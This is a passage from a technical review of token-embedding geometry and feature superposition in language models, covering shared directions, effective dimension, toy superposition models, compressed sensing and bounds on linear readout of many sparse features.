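- When both distributions were identical, a linear model gave all ten numbers nearly the same direction and failed to learn the task. A network with a nonlinear step learned it, and the order eventually appeared.

They then trained small language models with the Qwen2.5 architecture on five separate text collections. For the 10,000 most frequent tokens in each collection, they compared the cosines between embeddings with the cosines between next-token distributions. The two sets of cosines agreed best for the most similar pairs, and models with the Llama 2 architecture gave similar results. In the mathematics collection, "/a", "/b", "/c" and "/d" all serve as denominators, "\*" or ")" usually follows them, and their embeddings were very similar. The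 embedding of "/e", which fits the same spelling pattern but never occurred in that collection, was not similar to them. This is good evidence that the clusters come from usage and not from spelling as such.

The theory explains the shared direction less well. All tokens have some common followers, such as commas, and that alone would pull every embedding in the same direction. But the equation that Yao and Xu apply to language models omits the term that subtracts the model's own predictions. Once a model has learned the overall frequencies of tokens, this term should cancel most of the common pull, leaving the differences between a token's followers and the average. This would explain why untied input matrices have clear clusters but small means. The theory also omits attention, which moves information between positions, so it can't account for similarities that depend on longer contexts.

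### Local structure and structure shared across models

If the statistics of text shape embeddings, models with similar training data should arrange their embeddings similarly. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) compared models within each of the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They sampled 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair in each model, and correlated the results across models. Most correlations were high, even between models with different embedding dimensions. These correlations show that the models have similar patterns of cosines, but they don't measure how strongly each model's embeddings share a common direction, because adding a constant to all the cosines leaves a correlation unchanged.

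The untied Llama 3 models were an exception because their input embeddings did not agree well with those of the rest of the family, although their output vectors did. Part of the reason may be that the input embeddings contain little pattern to compare. The cosines in Llama-3.1-8B have a variance of about 0.0004, and random vectors would give 0.00024. If that random part is independent in each model, even two models with the same underlying pattern would have cosines with a correlation of only about 0.4.

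Lee and colleagues' second comparison supports this reading. They wrote each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, with weights adding up to 1. For most tokens, the weights were similar across models, this time including the Llama 3 input embeddings. Close neighbours stand out from the random background, so agreement between models is easier to detect among them.

They also conclude that embeddings lie on a low-dimensional surface, but their evidence is weak. For each token, they took its 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted how many perpendicular directions were needed to capture 95 per cent of the variance. In GPT-2 medium, which has 1,024 dimensions, the count for the tokens they list ranged from 508 for "56" to 635 for the fragment "oit". For random points, the count was 611. The tokens with lower counts do belong to meaningful groups, such as numbers, years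 and car makers, but their counts are at most 17 per cent below that of random points.

Quemy's measurements are stronger evidence of local structure. They use estimators that compare a token's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distances to the next few. In a high-dimensional cloud these distances are nearly equal, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. Earlier work with this method on the Pythia models had found that the dimension rose from 27 to 122 as the models grew. Quemy traced the rise to short embedding rows. Two perpendicular rows of length r are r√2 apart, but a row near the origin is only about r away from both. The short rows therefore become the nearest neighbours of the other rows, at almost equal distances, which inflates the estimate. When Quemy scaled all rows to length one, the estimate was between 10 and 17 for every Pythia model, across embedding sizes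 from 768 to 5,120 dimensions.

This figure is compatible with an effective dimension in the hundreds. The effective dimension measures how many directions the whole vocabulary spreads across, while the nearest-neighbour estimate measures how many directions vectors vary in around a single token. A long, winding ribbon, for example, is two-dimensional near any point but can curve through hundreds of dimensions.

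### A proof that assumes quasi-orthogonality

Huang and colleagues need near-perpendicular embeddings for a mathematical result, so their paper shows what the departures can cost a theory. They weight each token's unit vector v_k by its frequency p_k, which follows Zipf's law with α above 1, and form the matrix

Σ = p₁v₁v₁ᵀ + p₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … + p_Vv_Vv_Vᵀ

This is the same second-moment matrix, but with frequent tokens weighted more heavily. They assume that every pair of embeddings has a cosine of order 1/√d and conclude from this that the k-th largest eigenvalue of Σ approaches p_k as d grows, so the eigenvalues also follow a power law.

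The proof in their appendix has three steps. First, Σ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a V-by-V matrix with the frequencies on its diagonal and √(pᵢpⱼ) times the cosine of tokens i and j elsewhere. Second, a standard theorem bounds how far the off-diagonal entries can shift each eigenvalue from the corresponding frequency p_k. The bound they use is the square root of the sum of pᵢpⱼ·cos² over all pairs of different tokens. Third, if every cosine is of order 1/√d, so is this bound, and it goes to zero as d grows.

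The sum in the second step is an average squared cosine, with pairs weighted by frequency. The proof only requires this average to be small, which is a weaker condition than the paper's assumption that every pair is nearly perpendicular.

That makes it fairly robust to near-duplicates. Two tokens that each make up one ten-thousandth of the text add at most 0.00000002 to the sum, however similar they are. A pair of very common near-duplicates has a larger effect. If two tokens have the same frequency p and a cosine of 0.8, and are perpendicular to all the others, their eigenvalues are 1.8p and 0.2p instead of p and p, in any number of dimensions. Those two eigenvalues no longer match the token frequencies exactly, but the overall power law would still be recognizable with a few such pairs.

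The three steps also hold when the vocabulary is much larger than d, since V does not appear in the limit. But they do not establish the exact power law that the published argument then adopts for all d eigenvalues. For random vectors in 768 dimensions, the proof allows an error of about 0.036. With α at 1.1 and GPT-2's vocabulary, the four largest frequencies are about 0.139, 0.065, 0.042 and 0.030, so the permitted error is larger than the value itself from the fourth eigenvalue onwards. In 16,384 dimensions, with 128,000 tokens, the same happens after about the 13th. The eigenvalues of random vectors probably follow the frequencies further than the argument proves, because the limit treats the whole disturbance as if it fell on one eigenvalue.

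The third step fails when the embeddings share a direction, because the average squared cosine then stays large no matter how many dimensions there are. GPT-2's mean cosine is about seven and a half times 1/√768. If its frequent tokens overlap as much as the average pair does, the permitted error is about 0.27, which is larger than any token's frequency. The conclusion also fails, because the largest eigenvalue of Σ is at least the squared length of the frequency-weighted average vector, about 0.29, which is twice the frequency of the most common token.

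The power law could still hold despite the shared direction. Suppose every token has the same component along that direction and the remainders behave like random vectors. Removing the direction then leaves a matrix whose leading eigenvalues are close to 0.73·p_k, and by Cauchy's interlacing theorem each lies between two consecutive eigenvalues of Σ. The spectrum of Σ would therefore have one large outlier followed by roughly the predicted decline. A corrected version of the result would centre the embeddings first, or treat the largest eigenvalue separately.

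The paper's experiments do not test the assumption. Huang and colleagues measured singular values in the feed-forward blocks but did not measure cosines between token embeddings. They also trained their own model with the smallest GPT-2's architecture, so Luisto's figures for the released GPT-2 may not apply to it exactly. One of their measurements does suggest a dominant direction. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. At step 100 of the run without low-precision numbers, it was 1.08, so a single direction held about 93 per cent of that sum. A pure power law would need an α of about 4 to give so low a value, and word frequencies fall far less steeply than that.

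## Storing features and reading them back

Crowded or clustered directions harm superposition only if they make stored features harder to read. To judge that harm, we first need to know how well features can be read under ideal conditions, where their directions are independent and uniformly random. Typical interference then depends on the dimension d and the number of features active at once, k, but not on the number stored, m. In 4,096 dimensions, a model could store a million features and read them almost perfectly with 20 active. With 100 active, the same readout would produce about 700 false detections per input.

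### What a probe returns

If every representation vector has length one and the probe for feature i is its own representation vector wᵢ, the inner product of the probe with the hidden state h is

reading of feature i = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), summed over the other active features j

The first term is the wanted value and the sum is the interference. Each cosine wᵢ·wⱼ has mean zero and variance 1/d, and the cosines are independent, so their variances add. If every active feature has strength one, the interference on an inactive feature has variance k/d and standard deviation √(k/d). An active feature receives interference from only the k − 1 other active features. The contributions differ in sign and partly cancel, so interference grows with √k rather than k.

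Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the full distribution of the readings by holding h fixed. An inactive feature contributes nothing to h, so its direction is independent of h. Its reading is therefore the length of h, close to √k, times the cosine between two random directions. In thousands of dimensions, this reading is almost exactly normally distributed. With h fixed, the readings of different inactive features are also independent of one another.

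When feature strengths vary, the sum of their squares replaces k. One feature of strength 10 causes as much interference as 100 features of strength 1. Rescaling the hidden state does not help, because the normalisation step in a language model multiplies signal and interference by the same factor (Vompa, 2026, *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*).

Arranging the directions better would barely reduce typical interference either. By the argument behind the Welch bound, the best arrangement of a million directions in 4,096 dimensions would lower the standard deviation of the interference, averaged over all possible sets of active features, by about 0.2 per cent.

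### The toy model of Elhage and colleagues

The claim that networks store features this way goes back to experiments by Elhage and colleagues, who trained small networks to compress and restore a list of features. They built their artificial data on the assumptions that features are sparse, outnumber the dimensions, and vary in importance. Each feature xᵢ is active with a fixed probability p, in which case it takes a uniformly random value between 0 and 1, and is otherwise zero.

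The network has one matrix W, whose columns are the representation vectors. It computes h = Wx, which squeezes m feature values into d numbers, and then tries to restore them:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix Wᵀ reads each feature along its own representation vector, b is a list of learned constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second network is the same but has no ReLU. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network can drop a feature by shrinking its column of W to zero.

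In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear network and a ReLU network to store 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. The ReLU network did the same when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, starting with the less important features. With five features and two dimensions, the ReLU network stored two features when they were dense, four when each was zero 80 per cent of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was zero 90 per cent of the time.

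### Why a linear model gains nothing

Elhage and colleagues explain the linear result with a formula that they adapt from earlier work on linear networks. Up to constants, the loss is

Σ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

The first sum falls as the network stores more features at full length. The second rises with every overlap, and sparsity does not reduce it.

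Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each with variance V. If it stores one feature and guesses the average value of the other, its loss is V. If it stores both at full length in opposite directions, each reading contains the other feature's value as an error, and the loss is 2V. Shortening both vectors to length 1/√2 brings the loss back to V, because each reading then misses half of its feature's variance. Sharing the dimension can therefore match the loss from dropping a feature but not improve on it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair to show that the best linear decoder explains half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are, while a ReLU decoder explains nearly all of it when they are sparse.

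The same limit holds in higher dimensions. The matrix WᵀW has rank at most d, so its squared distance from the m-by-m identity is at least m − d. A linear model of m equally important, independent features therefore has a loss of at least (m − d)V, which is the loss from storing d features perfectly and ignoring the rest.

### What the ReLU and the bias change

Applying a ReLU to each reading from the two opposite vectors of length one removes the error when only one feature is active. If only the second feature is active, the first one's reading is −x₂, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, zero. Errors occur only when both features are active, and then each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is p²/3, compared with V = p/3 − p²/4 for dropping one feature, so sharing the dimension is better whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, the loss from sharing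 is 19 times smaller than the loss from dropping a feature.

The benefit of storing a feature thus grows in proportion to p, while the loss from sharing a direction grows with p². *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the same trade-off in terms of two kinds of interference. In "alternating" interference, one feature is active and the network must avoid reading it as the other, which a ReLU handles well. In "simultaneous" interference, both features are active and distort each other's readings. This is much harder to undo, but it happens with probability p² if the features are independent. Mutually exclusive features avoid simultaneous interference, so they can share a direction with little loss.

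If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the same calculation shows that sharing is better only when p is below 0.16, because sharing also disturbs the more important feature. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and found sharp transitions between dropping the second feature, sharing the dimension, and giving the dimension entirely to the second feature.

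The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias can also remove small positive interference. In the pentagon, each vector has a cosine of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two vectors. When one feature is active at full strength, the ReLU clears the two negative readings but leaves 0.31 on each neighbour. A bias of −0.45, together with vectors whose squared length is 1.45 instead of 1, would bring the neighbours' readings to zero and keep the active feature's reading at 1. But a feature with the value 0.5 would then read as 0.28. The trained networks had a milder version of this, with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

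This distortion matters less for binary features, which are either absent or present at full strength. Gurnee and colleagues note that toy networks seldom packed more than five continuous features into two dimensions but packed in many more binary ones, although the binary features in those experiments were also mutually exclusive.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. One difference is how many features are active at once. With very sparse data, the toy network seldom has more than one active feature, so each reading usually contains at most one overlap. A large language model may have dozens active on a single token, and a threshold then has to filter out the sum of dozens of overlaps.

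### A million features in 4,096 dimensions

Suppose a model stores a million binary features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions and counts a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. An inactive feature causes a false detection if its interference exceeds 0.5, and the model misses an active feature if its interference falls below −0.5. The normal distribution gives the expected number of each:

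| Active features k | Standard deviation of interference | Threshold in standard deviations | False detections per input | Missed features per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.070 | 7.2 | 0.0000004 | effectively 0 |
| 50 | 0.110 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 3.2 | 690 | 0.06 |

At k = 20, the model would average less than one false detection per two million inputs. At k = 50, it would average three false detections per input, and only about 5 per cent of inputs would have none. At k = 100, false detections would outnumber the real features by seven to one.

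The number of stored features has a much weaker effect than k. Ten times as many features give ten times as many false detections, whereas doubling k from 50 to 100 gives more than 200 times as many. With a million stored features, about 45 can be active before the expected number of false detections reaches one per input. With a billion, the limit is about 28, so storing a thousand times as many features reduces the permitted k by less than half.

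This comparison treats k and m as independent, but in practice they may rise together. Elhage and colleagues point out that if every feature has the same fixed probability of being active, k grows in proportion to m, and the number of features that fit grows only linearly with the dimension. If each feature is active on one input in 20,000, a million features give k = 50 on average. Adding another million such features would raise k to 100 and false detections from 3 to about 1,400. A model can store exponentially many features only if the additional ones are increasingly rare, so that k stays roughly constant.

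A threshold above 0.5 works better here because inactive features vastly outnumber active ones. At k = 100, raising the threshold to 0.7 would cut false detections from 690 to about 4, but the model would miss about 3 of the 100 active features. This works only if the active features have similar strengths. A feature of strength 0.7 would be exactly at the raised threshold, so the model would miss it half the time.

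### Decoding all the features together

A probe reads one feature at a time and treats the others as noise. A decoder that estimates all the features jointly can be more accurate because it can account for their overlaps. A simple example is Kanerva's procedure of finding the best match, subtracting it and repeating. Each correct subtraction removes one source of interference from all the remaining readings.

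Compressed sensing, a field that Candès, Tao, Donoho and others developed in the 2000s, provides the theory. Its central result, as Garg and colleagues state it, is that with suitably chosen directions, a dimension of order k·ln(m/k) is enough to recover every combination of k active features exactly. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed h, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This operation is nonlinear, but standard optimisation software can do it efficiently.

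If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, no two different lists with at most k active features can produce the same hidden state h. If they did, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and would produce a hidden state of zero, which linear independence rules out. For random directions, 2k dimensions are enough to meet this condition, so 100 dimensions would in principle identify 50 active features out of a million. But the decoder might have to search through all the possible sets, and the slightest noise could make it choose the wrong one.

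A practical guarantee requires a stronger condition, called the restricted isometry property. The map from feature values to hidden states must roughly preserve the length of every list with at most 2k nonzero entries. For any one set of 2k random directions, the probability of a serious distortion falls exponentially with d. The number of such sets is enormous, but its logarithm is only of order k·ln(m/k), so by the union bound, a dimension of that order is enough to make serious distortion unlikely in any of them. When the property holds, minimising the sum of absolute values finds the right list even with a little noise.

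For k = 50 and a million features, k·ln(m/k) is about 495. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, but 4,096 dimensions would be enough if it were no more than eight. No stable decoder can improve on this order of growth. Elhage and colleagues apply a known lower bound to their toy network and show that, under the same isometry condition, it also needs a dimension of order k·ln(m/k) to restore every such list accurately.

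Vompa tested whether joint decoding helps on real hidden states, using sparse autoencoders that allowed 32 active features. One version found the features in a single pass, and another used 32 steps of matching pursuit, a procedure like Kanerva's. Vompa then replaced the hidden states in layer 18 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each version's reconstruction. The single-pass reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100, and matching pursuit raised it by 0.041. In a vision model, the increases were 0.056 and 0.020. Another joint decoding method, which adjusts all the estimates together, improved the vision results but made the Qwen3 results worse at eight and sixteen steps. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very strong activations in the language model, which matching pursuit removes first.

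These results suggest that hidden states contain information that a single linear pass misses. They do not show that the language model itself decodes its features jointly, and Vompa describes the link to how language models work as speculative.

### A linear readout that works for every input

The next layer of a network begins with a linear step, so features are most useful to it if fixed linear probes can read them. Garg and colleagues prove that a dimension of order k²·ln m is enough for such probes to read every feature to within ε, for every possible set of k active features with values between −1 and 1. The active features can shift a reading by at most k times the coherence, so a coherence of ε/k is enough. The union bound for random directions then gives the required dimension, which grows by a factor of k² when the tolerance tightens from ε to ε/k.

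They also prove that the factor k² is almost unavoidable, even if each probe may differ from its feature's representation vector. Their proof shows that with too few dimensions, some probe must overlap with too many features:

1. Arrange the inner products of all m probes with all m representation vectors in a table. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, since each probe must read its own feature, and its rank is at most d.
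2. By Alon's theorem, a table of low rank with a diagonal like this must have a large entry elsewhere. This applies to any group of m/(4k + 1) features, so every such group contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
3. Draw a link between every two features that interfere this much. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of links, shows that if every group of that size contains a link, there are at least 2km links in total.
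4. Each link gives at least one probe a large overlap, so some probe has at least 2k of them. At least k of these have the same sign.
5. If those k features are active together, their interference exceeds ε, which contradicts the requirement.

The resulting lower bound is of order (k²/ln k)·ln(m/k), which nearly matches the upper bound. For an error of 0.5 and k = 50, the theorem applies once m exceeds 2.5 million.

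Garg and colleagues extend the bound to binary features with a threshold, and conclude that adding a bias and an increasing function such as a ReLU does not change the order of growth. This is compatible with the toy model, where the ReLU was decisive, because the two results measure success differently. The toy network must output exact values, so a small false reading counts as an error until the ReLU removes it, whereas Garg and colleagues ignore errors smaller than ε. A ReLU can clean up readings that are already on the correct side of a threshold, but it cannot separate present features from absent ones if their linear readings overlap, because an increasing function never reverses the order of the readings.

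### A linear readout for a fixed set of features

Vompa weakens the requirement. Choose one set of k active features first, then draw the directions at random, and ask only that all m readings be accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Without noise, it is enough that

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ)

The required dimension d grows with k·ln m, and Vompa notes that this rate was already known in hyperdimensional computing. The proof first bounds the interference on one feature, which is a sum of k cosines. For a fixed probe, each cosine is symmetric around zero, and its even moments are no larger than those of a normal variable with variance 1/d. The sum therefore exceeds ε in absolute value with probability at most 2·exp(−dε²/2k). A union bound over all m features multiplies this probability by m, and setting the result equal to δ and solving for d gives the formula.

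With k = 50, a million features, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the formula gives about 7,650 dimensions. The bound is fairly tight, since the normal approximation gives about 6,600. Vompa compared the approximation with 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of up to 24 active features, 4,096 stored features and 512 dimensions, and found that it became accurate as failures became rare. Noise in the hidden state raises the required number of dimensions because it uses up part of the permitted error. If noise uses up a fifth of that error, the requirement rises from 7,650 to about 11,900 dimensions.

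### Why the two requirements differ so much

For the same million features, k = 50 and error of 0.5, the random construction of Garg and colleagues needs a coherence of at most 0.01. The union bound guarantees that such directions exist in about 550,000 dimensions, and a single random draw has a 99 per cent chance of producing them in about 645,000. Both figures are still more than half of the million dimensions that would give every feature its own perpendicular direction.

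The figure of 550,000 is 72 times Vompa's 7,650. A factor of 50 comes from adding up the sizes of 50 overlaps in the worst-case argument, whereas the overlaps can cancel in the fixed-set argument. The remaining factor of about 1.4 comes from bounding the overlap of every pair of features in the worst-case argument, rather than only each feature's total interference.

Interference cancels reliably only if the set of active features is chosen independently of the directions. With random directions in 7,650 dimensions, the interference from 50 features chosen in advance is typically about 0.08 in size. But someone who knew the directions could pick an absent feature and activate the 50 others that overlap with it most. The absent feature would then have a reading of about 2.4, nearly five times the threshold. Such sets are rare, but there are about 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features from a million,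 so a vast number of sets could fail without violating Vompa's guarantee.

Much of the factor of 72 also comes from using random directions, which do poorly in the worst case. In 16,384 dimensions there are 134 million Kerdock directions, and no two have a cosine larger than 1/128, so any 50 active features shift a reading by at most 0.39. This meets the worst-case requirement with about a thirtieth of the 550,000 dimensions that random directions need. It is close to the best possible if each feature's probe is its own representation vector. For every set of 50 to be safe, each feature must have a cosine below 0.01 with almost all the others, and the argument behind the Welch bound then requires at least 9,900 dimensions.

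A guarantee for every input therefore need not require many more dimensions than a guarantee for a fixed set when k is 50. The difference grows with k. For 500 active features, Vompa's formula gives about 76,000 dimensions, while the same Welch argument gives a minimum of 440,000. In 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee covers every set of up to 31 active features with the Kerdock directions, but only sets of up to four with the union bound for a million random directions.

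| Requirement for m = 1 million, k = 50, error 0.5 | Growth of d | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint decoding, every set (exact recovery) | k·ln(m/k) | 495 times an unspecified constant |
| Linear readout, a fixed set, 1% failure | k·ln m | 7,650 |
| Linear readout, every set, Kerdock directions | k², for m up to about d²/2 | 16,384 |
| Linear readout, every set, random directions | k²·ln m | 550,000 |

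A language model falls between the fixed-set case and the worst case. Its active features aren't chosen to cause the largest reading errors, but they aren't independent of its feature directions either, because the text determines which features occur together and training on similar text shapes the directions. Depending on how training arranges the directions of features that often co-occur, their overlaps could hurt the readings more or less than random overlaps would, or even improve them.

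### When the model computes with the readings

Stored features are useful only if later layers can combine them, and combining them leaves less room for error. Li and colleagues study a layer that computes whether both features in each pair are active. It adds the readings of the two features and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum is 2 plus interference if both features are active and 1 plus interference if only one is, so the natural threshold is 1.5.

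They compare two standards. The first requires the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, and the second requires the probability that all outputs are correct to approach one. When k grows much more slowly than m, the first needs about 16k·ln m dimensions and the second needs half as many. They differ because many pairs use the same reading. If one inactive feature reads 0.5 too high, roughly half of its pairs with the 50 active features give the wrong answer at once. This may be rare, but the first standard counts each wrong answer, while the second counts them all as one failure. Choosing the best threshold instead of 1.5 lowers the two requirements to 4k·ln m and 2k·ln m.

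Realistic sizes are still far from these limits. For k = 50 and a million features, their more detailed formulas give about 14,200 and 13,000 dimensions with the threshold at 1.5, and about 9,800 and 9,300 with the best threshold. The corresponding estimate for reading single features at a threshold of 0.5 is about 5,500 dimensions.

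## Working out what each departure does to stored features

These requirements assume that feature directions are independent and evenly spread. Trained token embeddings are neither, and a model's feature directions may not be either. If feature directions depart from the random baseline in the same ways as token embeddings, the simplest readout, which uses each feature's own representation vector as its probe, can fail badly. A different probe fixes some of these failures, and some overlap between feature directions doesn't harm the readout.

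### A shared direction shifts every reading

If the cosines between features average c instead of zero, the k active features raise an inactive feature's reading by about kc. These contributions have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to k, whereas random interference grows only with √k. With c = 0.1 and k = 50, inactive features have readings of about 5.0 and active ones about 5.9, so a threshold of 0.5 would count every feature as present. Even a mean cosine of 0.017, the value for Qwen3-8B's token embeddings, would raise the inactive features' readings to 0.85.

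If k never changed, a bias would solve the problem. The gap between active and inactive features has shrunk only from 1 to 0.9, so a threshold of 5.45 would separate them. Centring the hidden states has the same effect.

Neither remedy works when k varies. If features become active independently of one another, k has a standard deviation of about 7, which shifts every reading by 0.7, more than the 0.45 margin on each side of the threshold. On an input with 60 active features, the inactive ones read about 6.0, so nearly all of a million features count as present. On an input with 40, the active ones read about 4.9, so they all fall below the threshold. Variation in strength causes the same problem, because the offset is c times the sum of the active strengths. With c at 0.017, the typical shift from variation in k is 0.12, about as large as the random interference for k = 50 in 4,096 dimensions.

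Changing the probes removes the offset for any number of active features k. Each representation vector has a part along the shared direction and a remainder of its own. A probe made only from the remainder is perpendicular to the shared direction, so it doesn't pick up the offset, though this uses up one dimension. The shared part is still in the hidden state, and with c = 0.1 and k = 50 it accounts for about 85 per cent of the squared length. Once the model has normalised the hidden state to a fixed length, each feature's own signal is about two and a half times weaker than it would be without the shared direction, so rounding errors and other noise distort it more.

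### Uneven spread acts like a loss of dimensions

Once the shared direction is removed, the variance of the interference is k divided by the effective dimension, rather than by d. The shared direction has to be removed first because the formula assumes that contributions average zero, and it underestimates the interference if a shared direction remains. The table uses a million features and a threshold of half the signal. For the two models, it assumes that features are spread as unevenly as the token embeddings.

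| Effective dimension | Source | Standard deviation of interference, k = 50 | False detections per input, k = 50 | Largest k with one false detection per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | Random directions | 0.11 | 3 | 45 |
| 2,400 | Llama-3.1-8B after centring | 0.14 | 270 | 27 |
| 1,000 | Illustration | 0.22 | 12,700 | 11 |
| 530 | LLaDA-8B after centring | 0.31 | 52,000 | 6 |

The effective dimensions of the two models are lower bounds, so the models could have fewer false detections than estimated. Reducing the effective dimension from 4,096 to 1,000 only doubles interference, but it multiplies false detections by about 4,000 because the threshold falls from 4.5 standard deviations to 2.2. The permitted k falls in proportion to the effective dimension.

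Whether a better probe helps depends on why the effective dimension is low. In 4,096 dimensions, a single direction can reduce the effective dimension to about 1,000 if it carries just 2.8 per cent of every vector's squared length, with half the features on each side. Probes perpendicular to that direction would bring false detections back to about three. But if the features are spread evenly over only 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, there is no dominant direction to remove, so changing the probes gains almost nothing. The eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix show which case applies.

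### Near-duplicates and clumps do local damage

If two features have a cosine of 0.8 and one of them is active, the other reads about 0.8 and almost always counts as present. Adding dimensions would not help, since the error comes from one large overlap. Fifty active features with one near-duplicate each would cause about 50 extra false detections, but all of them would be near-duplicates of features that are present. That may not matter to a later layer that treats "cat" and "Cat" alike.

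Looser clusters cause errors only when several members are active together. With cosines of 0.3, one active neighbour raises a reading to 0.3, below the threshold, but two raise it to 0.6, above the threshold.

A clump of rare features causes rare but large failures. Suppose 5,000 features have cosines of 0.9 with one another, and some one of them is active on one input in a thousand. On that input, nearly all the others are falsely detected. This averages about five false detections per input, although 999 inputs in a thousand have none from this source.

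### Overlap that a different probe removes

Removing the shared direction from a probe is one case of a more general result. Garg and colleagues show that a feature's representation vector must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' probe vectors, but need not be nearly perpendicular to their representation vectors. They illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors overlap in a plane.

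Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6). These are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.8. If "cat" has the value 1 and "happy" has the value 0.5, the hidden state is (1.4, 0.3). Probing with the representation vectors gives 1.4 for "cat" and 1.3 for "happy", both too high. The probes (1, −4/3) for "cat" and (0, 5/3) for "happy" avoid this error because each has an inner product of 1 with its own feature's vector and 0 with the other's. They give 1.4 − 0.4 = 1 and (5/3) × 0.3 = 0.5, the correct values.

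The drawback is that both new probes have length 5/3, so they amplify noise from everything else in the hidden state, including interference from other features, by that factor. For a pair like this among a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with k = 50, the interference rises from 0.11 to 0.18. Even so, the chance of falsely detecting one member when the other is active drops from near certainty to about one in 300, and the added noise affects only the readouts of these two features.

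Garg and colleagues extend the idea to any number of features. They start with one vector per feature, all nearly perpendicular, then add the same long vector s to every representation vector and another long vector t, nearly perpendicular to s, to every probe. If s and t are three times as long as the original vectors, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probes. A feature's own probe and representation vector have a cosine of about 0.1. Readings stay accurate because s and t barely overlap with each other or with the original vectors. The required dimension still grows as k²·ln m, though the constant in their proof is 256 times larger. The constant grows because the proof allows s and t to overlap slightly with each other and with the original vectors. Making them exactly perpendicular would add only two dimensions.

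Such arrangements need long vectors. Garg and colleagues show that if no representation or probe vector is longer than 1, then as the permitted error approaches zero, different features must become perpendicular and each probe must line up with its own representation vector. Their limit on the cosine between features is loose at realistic errors, allowing up to 0.55 at an error of 0.1. For "cat" and "happy", stretching the representation vectors and shrinking the probes until all four have length 1.29 leaves the readings unchanged. At that length and zero error, the largest cosine the limit allows is 0.8, which is exactly the cosine between the two features.

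A high cosine between two features' representation vectors means that a model needs longer probe vectors to tell the features apart, and so tolerates less noise, but it doesn't prove that the model confuses them.

### Overlap between features that occur together

For features that tend to be active together, overlap can improve the readings. Take two equally common binary features that have to share one dimension, and let r be the chance that one is active when the other is. There are two obvious arrangements:

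- Both vectors point the same way, each with squared length 0.5. If both features are active, each reads 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. If only one is active, both read 0.5.
- The vectors point in opposite directions at full length, as in the toy model with a ReLU. Each feature reads correctly alone, but both read 0 when they are active together.

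If each feature is active with probability p, the expected squared error is p(1 − r) for the aligned pair and 2pr for the opposite pair. Alignment gives the lower error when r is above one third. It also needs half the total squared length, so weight decay favours it further.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested whether this happens with the correlations found in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common function words, and recorded which of them occurred in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave 1.6 million training samples, each a list of 10,000 zeros and ones. They then trained the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues to compress each list into a few hundred numbers and reconstruct it. The true features are known because each one is the presence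 of a word.

Their explanation starts with a network without a ReLU. The best linear network keeps the d directions along which the data vary most. If the data vary only along those directions, interference supplies exactly the part of each feature's value that its own shortened vector leaves out. The squared lengths of the representation vectors then add up to d, whereas they would add up to about m if the network stored every feature at full length. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are 200 and about 10,000. Real text does not fit this condition exactly, but its word correlations are concentrated in relatively few directions, so the network can still use helpful interference while the ReLU removes much of the rest. Elhage and colleagues had found in earlier toy models that correlated features tend to take perpendicular directions. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference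 to the artificial data used in those models, which varied substantially along all its principal directions.

An artificial example with 12 features, correlated in a circle like the months, shows the change from one strategy to the other. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as the linear network did. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each feature a direction perpendicular to all the others.

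In the network trained on Wikipedia text, words with related meanings formed clusters when there were 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 and reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. This part of the evidence consists mainly of two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances, although three mapping methods gave similar clusters. The measurements of individual words are more convincing:

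- The months formed a circle, and none was perpendicular to another. A linear decoder still recovered them with an R² of 0.98, where R² is the share of a word's variance that the reconstruction explains.
- "Beatles" had an R² above 0.5 on held-out text but close to zero when it was the only word present. Its reconstruction was better in context than alone in 81 per cent of the samples that contained it.
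- "Christmas" read only about 0.2 by itself. Words such as "December" and "Day" raised it towards 1.

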